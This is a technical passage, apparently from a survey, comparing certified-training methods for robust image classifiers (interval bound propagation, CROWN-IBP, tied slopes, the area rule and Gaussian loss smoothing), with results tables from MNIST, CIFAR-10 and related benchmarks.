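where g_j is the margin over rival class j. Certified training replaces each margin with its lower bound over a ball of radius ε. A lower margin always means a higher loss, so the result is at least as high as the loss at any input in the ball. With one rival class, a lower bound of 2 gives a loss of 0.13, and a lower bound of −1 gives 1.31. Adversarial training instead uses the loss at the worst input that an attack finds, which may be far below the true worst case.

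Training calculates gradients the same way α-CROWN does, but it updates the weights while a fixed rule sets the slopes. The rule therefore affects training through the gradients it produces as well as the tightness of its bounds. The network also adapts to the rule, since training reduces the error of the lines the rule selects and may leave other lines a bad fit.

Clean accuracy is the percentage of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust at radius ε. All radii in this section are for the ℓ∞ norm.

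### Tied slopes, intervals and CROWN-IBP

Wong and Kolter trained with tied slopes in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*. This is slow because it requires backward passes for the hidden layers. Interval bound propagation (IBP) avoids these passes by training on bounds computed with interval arithmetic. If the input intervals of a linear layer with weights W and bias b have centres μ and half-widths r, its output intervals have centres Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r. A ReLU turns [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)]. Computing the bounds takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

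Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, combined the two approaches. Their method, CROWN-IBP, takes the hidden intervals from IBP and runs a single backward pass from the margins, with the area rule. The loss uses a weighted average of two lower bounds on each margin,

(1 − β) × IBP bound + β × CROWN-IBP bound,

which is itself a valid lower bound. In most of their runs β falls from 1 to 0 while ε grows to its full size, so training ends on intervals alone. The exception is CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where β stays at 1.

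The table gives clean and certified accuracy in percent. The tied-slope figures come from a 2018 follow-up by Wong and others, which used different networks, so small differences from the other columns mean little.

| Dataset and ε | Tied slopes | IBP | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.9 / 96.3 | 98.9 / 97.3 | 98.8 / 97.8 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 85.1 / 56.9 | 97.9 / 91.5 | 98.2 / 93.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 68.3 / 53.9 | 60.8 / 44.8 | 71.5 / 54.0 |
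| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 28.7 / 21.8 | 41.6 / 29.2 | 46.0 / 33.1 |

The radius matters more than how tight the rule is. On CIFAR-10, training with tied slopes gives certified accuracy 9 points higher than training with interval bounds at 2/255, but 7 points lower at 8/255. CROWN-IBP does best throughout, but at the larger radii it uses the area rule only early in training, when interval bounds are so loose that IBP alone often diverges. Its results at those radii therefore don't show that the area rule is a good objective for the end of training.

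Zhang and colleagues suspect that linear bounds restrict the network too much at large ε. They trained a small MNIST network while raising ε from 0 to 0.3 and tracked the size of one layer's weights. With tied slopes, the weights did not grow, and from about ε = 0.2 they shrank slightly while the share of uncertified images rose. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing.

### Checking a network trained with intervals

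Interval bounds are much looser than those from either slope rule on ordinary networks, but tighter on networks trained with IBP. On one IBP-trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3, Zhang and colleagues certified 89.3% of images with intervals, 34.7% with the area rule and 2.2% with tied slopes.

Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, traced this to the choice of lines. They proved that IBP is backward bound propagation with constant lines, 0 below an unstable ReLU and u above it. The area rule's lower line can be y, which drops below 0 for negative y, so the rule can do worse than IBP. They compared the area rule with a "tight" strategy that always uses slope 0 for the lower line and the chord for the upper line. The chord never rises above u, and a neuron that is always on keeps its exact line y instead of the constants l and u.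 Every line is therefore at least as close to the ReLU as IBP's, and they proved that the final bound is at least as tight as IBP's on every network.

The network that earlier gave an interval-arithmetic range of [−56, 32] shows the difference. It is also a worked example in Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, the paper behind the auto_LiRPA library. With lower slope 0, their backward pass gives [−42, 24.28]. One of its second-layer neurons has the pre-activation

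4·ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(−3x₁ + 4x₂),

with x₁ in [−2, 2] and x₂ in [−1, 3]. The true maximum is 22. Intervals and lower slope 0 both give an upper limit of 28, tied slopes give 31.5 and the area rule gives 38.7. The second ReLU has the interval [−10, 18], so the area rule picks slope 1. At the bound's worst input that ReLU's pre-activation is −10, and the line y turns an output of 0 into −10, which the weight of −2 converts into an error of 20.

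Lyu and colleagues measured the same effect on a CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP and checked at 8/255. Interval bounds certified 29.9% of images. Adding CROWN-IBP's backward pass lowered this to 14.3% with the area rule and raised it to 30.0% with slope 0. The gain from slope 0 is tiny because most neurons in the network are always off, and all the methods agree on those neurons. In an ordinarily trained network, where more than 95% of neurons were unstable, the area rule was usually tighter than slope 0. Lyu and colleagues compared the rules only on finished networks and did not train a separate network with each slope rule.

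In the auto_LiRPA paper, Xu and colleagues trained four large architectures on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, once with intervals alone and once with interval bounds plus a backward pass. The backward pass raised certified accuracy by 2 to 3 points on each. The best network's clean accuracy rose from 42.1% to 46.3%, and its certified accuracy from 30.4% to 33.4%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the gains at 1/255 were 0.7 to 1.4 points, and the best network reached 27.8% clean and 15.9% certified accuracy. These experiments do not compare one slope rule with another.

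A technique called loss fusion made training on 200 classes feasible. CROWN-IBP carries one row of coefficients back through the network for each class. Xu and colleagues treat the loss as the network's output, so they need only one row. The Tiny-ImageNet runs exceeded the available memory without loss fusion. Training with it took about 3 to 5 times as long as ordinary training.

### The paradox of certified training

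In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same networks with several bounds and checked each network with the bound used to train it. The figures are again clean and certified accuracy. The last column uses CROWN-IBP's bound throughout, without switching to intervals. FashionMNIST contains pictures of clothing, and SVHN photographs of house numbers.

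| Dataset, network and ε | IBP | Tied slopes | Area rule | CROWN-IBP bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, dense, 0.3 | 88.7 / 74.0 | 87.4 / 64.2 | 84.9 / 57.3 | 92.2 / 70.5 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 0.3 | 95.9 / 86.8 | 92.5 / 69.8 | 92.6 / 70.2 | 93.4 / 75.4 |
| FashionMNIST, dense, 0.3 | 54.8 / 40.4 | 51.0 / 35.0 | 52.4 / 30.2 | 69.6 / 41.1 |
| FashionMNIST, convolutional, 0.3 | 76.5 / 52.0 | 56.3 / 34.0 | 56.4 / 31.5 | 68.9 / 40.0 |
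| SVHN, convolutional, 8/255 | 41.6 / 28.9 | 38.7 / 24.5 | 44.0 / 23.4 | 65.8 / 27.5 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 8/255 | 39.8 / 29.0 | 36.5 / 22.8 | out of memory | 37.4 / 24.3 |

Intervals have the highest certified accuracy in five of the six rows, although they are by far the loosest of these bounds on an ordinarily trained network.

Some of the differences depend on the random seed or the learning rate. The IBP results on MNIST are the best of ten random seeds, and the dense network's average was 70.7%, level with the CROWN-IBP bound's single run. When Jovanović and colleagues doubled the learning rate, IBP, tied slopes and the area rule all certified about 61% on that network. On the convolutional MNIST network, however, IBP led both slope rules by more than 14 points in every variation of the training set-up. The paradox is rare at small radii. At ε = 0.1, for example, the dense MNIST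 network reached 92.5% with tied slopes, 91.6% with the area rule and 89.5% with IBP.

Another experiment tests the two claims separately by checking every trained network with every bound. The paper's column headings for tied slopes and the area rule are evidently swapped, because they contradict its main results. The table below, with the headings corrected, gives certified accuracy for the convolutional MNIST network at ε = 0.3.

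| Training bound | Checked with IBP | Checked with tied slopes | Checked with the area rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 86.8 | 12.4 | 46.7 |
| Tied slopes | 0.4 | 69.8 | 74.0 |
| Area rule | 0.0 | 65.2 | 70.2 |

On each of these MNIST networks, the area rule certifies more than tied slopes do. But the network trained with tied slopes does better than the one trained with the area rule, even when both are checked with the area rule. The same holds for the dense network and for both networks at ε = 0.1, where the differences are at most 1.6 points.

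### Jumps and sensitivity

With a perfect optimiser, part of the paradox could not occur. Suppose one bound is at least as tight as another on every network. Take the network on which the looser bound certifies the most images. The tighter bound certifies at least as many on that same network, so its own best network must be at least as good. Jovanović and colleagues state this as a theorem and show how far practice departs from it. A bound called hBox improves on IBP by keeping the exact line for neurons that are always on, so it can never certify less on a given network. Training the dense MNIST network with hBox nevertheless gave 57.0%, compared with 74.0% for IBP. The better weights exist, but gradient descent did not find them. (The theorem does not rank the area rule against tied slopes or intervals, since neither slope rule is tighter than the others on every network.)

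Jovanović and colleagues propose two reasons why gradient descent fails. The first is discontinuity, and the area rule's jump at u = |l| is an example. Consider an output ReLU(x + w) + 1 with x between −1 and 1, where w is the weight to train. Its true minimum is 1 for every w from −1 to 1. The lower bounds are:

- **Intervals:** 1, for every w.
- **Tied slopes:** (1 + w²)/2, which passes smoothly through 0.5 at w = 0.
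- **Area rule:** 1 if w is at most 0, and w if w is positive.

Under the area rule, a small step from w = −0.01 to w = 0.01 lowers the bound from 1 to 0.01, and the gradient before the step does not indicate this drop. In a large network, any unstable neuron can cause such a jump. Tied slopes never cause one, because the tied slope approaches 1 as l approaches 0 and approaches 0 as u approaches 0, matching the exact line used once the neuron becomes stable.

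The second reason is sensitivity. Jovanović and colleagues shift the first layer's weights by an amount δ and examine how complicated the final bound is as a function of δ. With intervals, the bound is piecewise linear in δ. The chord's slope, u/(u − l), is a ratio of two linear functions of δ, and later layers multiply and add many such ratios. With three layers of weights and 100 neurons per layer, the bound can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. Both slope rules use the chord, so both have this problem. However, the degree is a worst case and does not measure how rough the loss is in practice.

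The results fit this account only partly. Tied slopes have no jumps, yet they score 17 points lower than intervals on the convolutional MNIST network, so discontinuity cannot be the whole explanation. If the jumps do additional harm, tied slopes should train better than the area rule. They did in ten of twelve training set-ups on the dense MNIST network, but in only four on the convolutional one, where most differences were about a point or less. The CROWN-IBP bound is both discontinuous and sensitive, but it beat tied slopes in all six rows of the main table. Jovanović and colleagues answer that it has fewer jumps than the area rule with full backward passes and a lower worst-case degree than tied slopes. That is reasonable, but it means that knowing only whether a bound is discontinuous and whether it is sensitive is not enough to predict the ranking.

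The best direct evidence about jumps comes from experiments that deliberately loosened the intervals. One version widened every interval by 1 on each side before each ReLU and reached 80.0% certified accuracy on the convolutional MNIST network. Other versions widened the intervals by less, but by an amount that jumped as the limits changed. Certified accuracy rose to 81.8% with few jumps but fell to an average of 57.0% with a thousand times as many, even though the intervals were still tighter than in the version without jumps. Jumps can therefore do serious harm, but a few can be worth accepting for a tighter bound. There is no equally direct test of sensitivity.

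Fixing the lower slope removes the area rule's jump but creates another. If the slope is always 0, the new jump is at l = 0, where a neuron becomes always on and its lower line switches from 0 to y. Fixing the slope at 1 moves the jump to u = 0. Jovanović and colleagues tried these and many other modifications, and none gave better training results than interval bounds.

### Training on a smoothed loss

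*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) keeps the tight bound but changes the optimisation, averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights. The paper proves that the averaged loss has no jumps and that its local optima are less sharp. The noise must be large enough to remove the bad optima but small enough not to flatten the good ones.

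The average has no exact formula, so they estimate it in two ways. PGPE, the slower method, compares the loss at many pairs of randomly shifted weights and doesn't require the gradient of the bound. They checked all networks with the same branch-and-bound verifier, regardless of the bound used in training, so the results can be used to compare how well each bound works for training. The table gives clean and certified accuracy for a small convolutional network.

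| Dataset and ε | IBP, ordinary gradient | Area rule, ordinary gradient | IBP, PGPE | Area rule, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 96.0 / 91.2 | 96.0 / 90.0 | 94.5 / 87.0 | 97.4 / 91.5 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 91.0 / 77.2 | 85.7 / 66.7 | 89.2 / 74.0 | 91.1 / 74.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 48.1 / 37.7 | 47.7 / 36.7 | 44.6 / 34.1 | 54.2 / 39.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.6 / 25.7 | 33.1 / 23.0 | 30.5 / 21.8 | 31.4 / 22.2 |

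With PGPE, the area rule beats intervals in every row, partly because PGPE made the interval results worse. Compared with intervals trained with ordinary gradients, the area rule with PGPE is about 0.3 and 1.3 points better at the smaller radii but 3 and 3.5 points worse at the larger ones. PGPE also allowed Balauca and colleagues to train with α-CROWN, using a single step of slope optimisation. A tiny MNIST network trained this way was certified on 85.15% of images, against 85.00% with the area rule, a difference too small to show that optimised slopes help in training.

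The faster method, randomised gradient smoothing, averages ordinary gradients at a few shifted copies of the weights. On a five-layer CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, certified accuracy was 45.4% with intervals, 53.2% with the area rule and ordinary gradients, and 54.9% with the area rule and averaged gradients. Clean accuracy rose in the same order, from 54.9% to 65.4% to 67.9%. The area rule achieved most of the gain over intervals with ordinary gradients, so the paradox did not appear on this network.

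Averaging gradients does not fully account for jumps. In the one-neuron example, the area rule's gradient is 0 on one side of w = 0 and 1 on the other, so no average of the two reflects the drop at w = 0. Smoothing helped anyway, which suggests that jumps were not the only obstacle. A clearer test would apply it to tied slopes, which are sensitive but continuous, but Balauca and colleagues did not include them.

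Interval bounds still have the advantage of needing less computation. On a CIFAR-10 network with 1.25 million parameters, the area rule with averaged gradients reached 72.6% clean and 59.3% certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 2/255. MTL-IBP, which combines interval bounds with adversarial training, reached 70.6% and 56.4% on the same network. But on a network with 17 million parameters, where the area rule's backward passes were too computationally demanding, MTL-IBP reached 78.8% and 63.2%. Methods like MTL-IBP deliberately train on a loss that may understate the worst case, but their certificates remain valid because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

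Intervals were still the standard choice for training in 2026. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes IBP as the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training, and *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) repeats that tighter relaxations do not necessarily train better networks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also notes that intervals are used during training, while the branch-and-bound verifiers that check the result use tighter bounds. It cites recent work on the optimisation problems of tighter relaxations, which can give the trained networks greater representational power.
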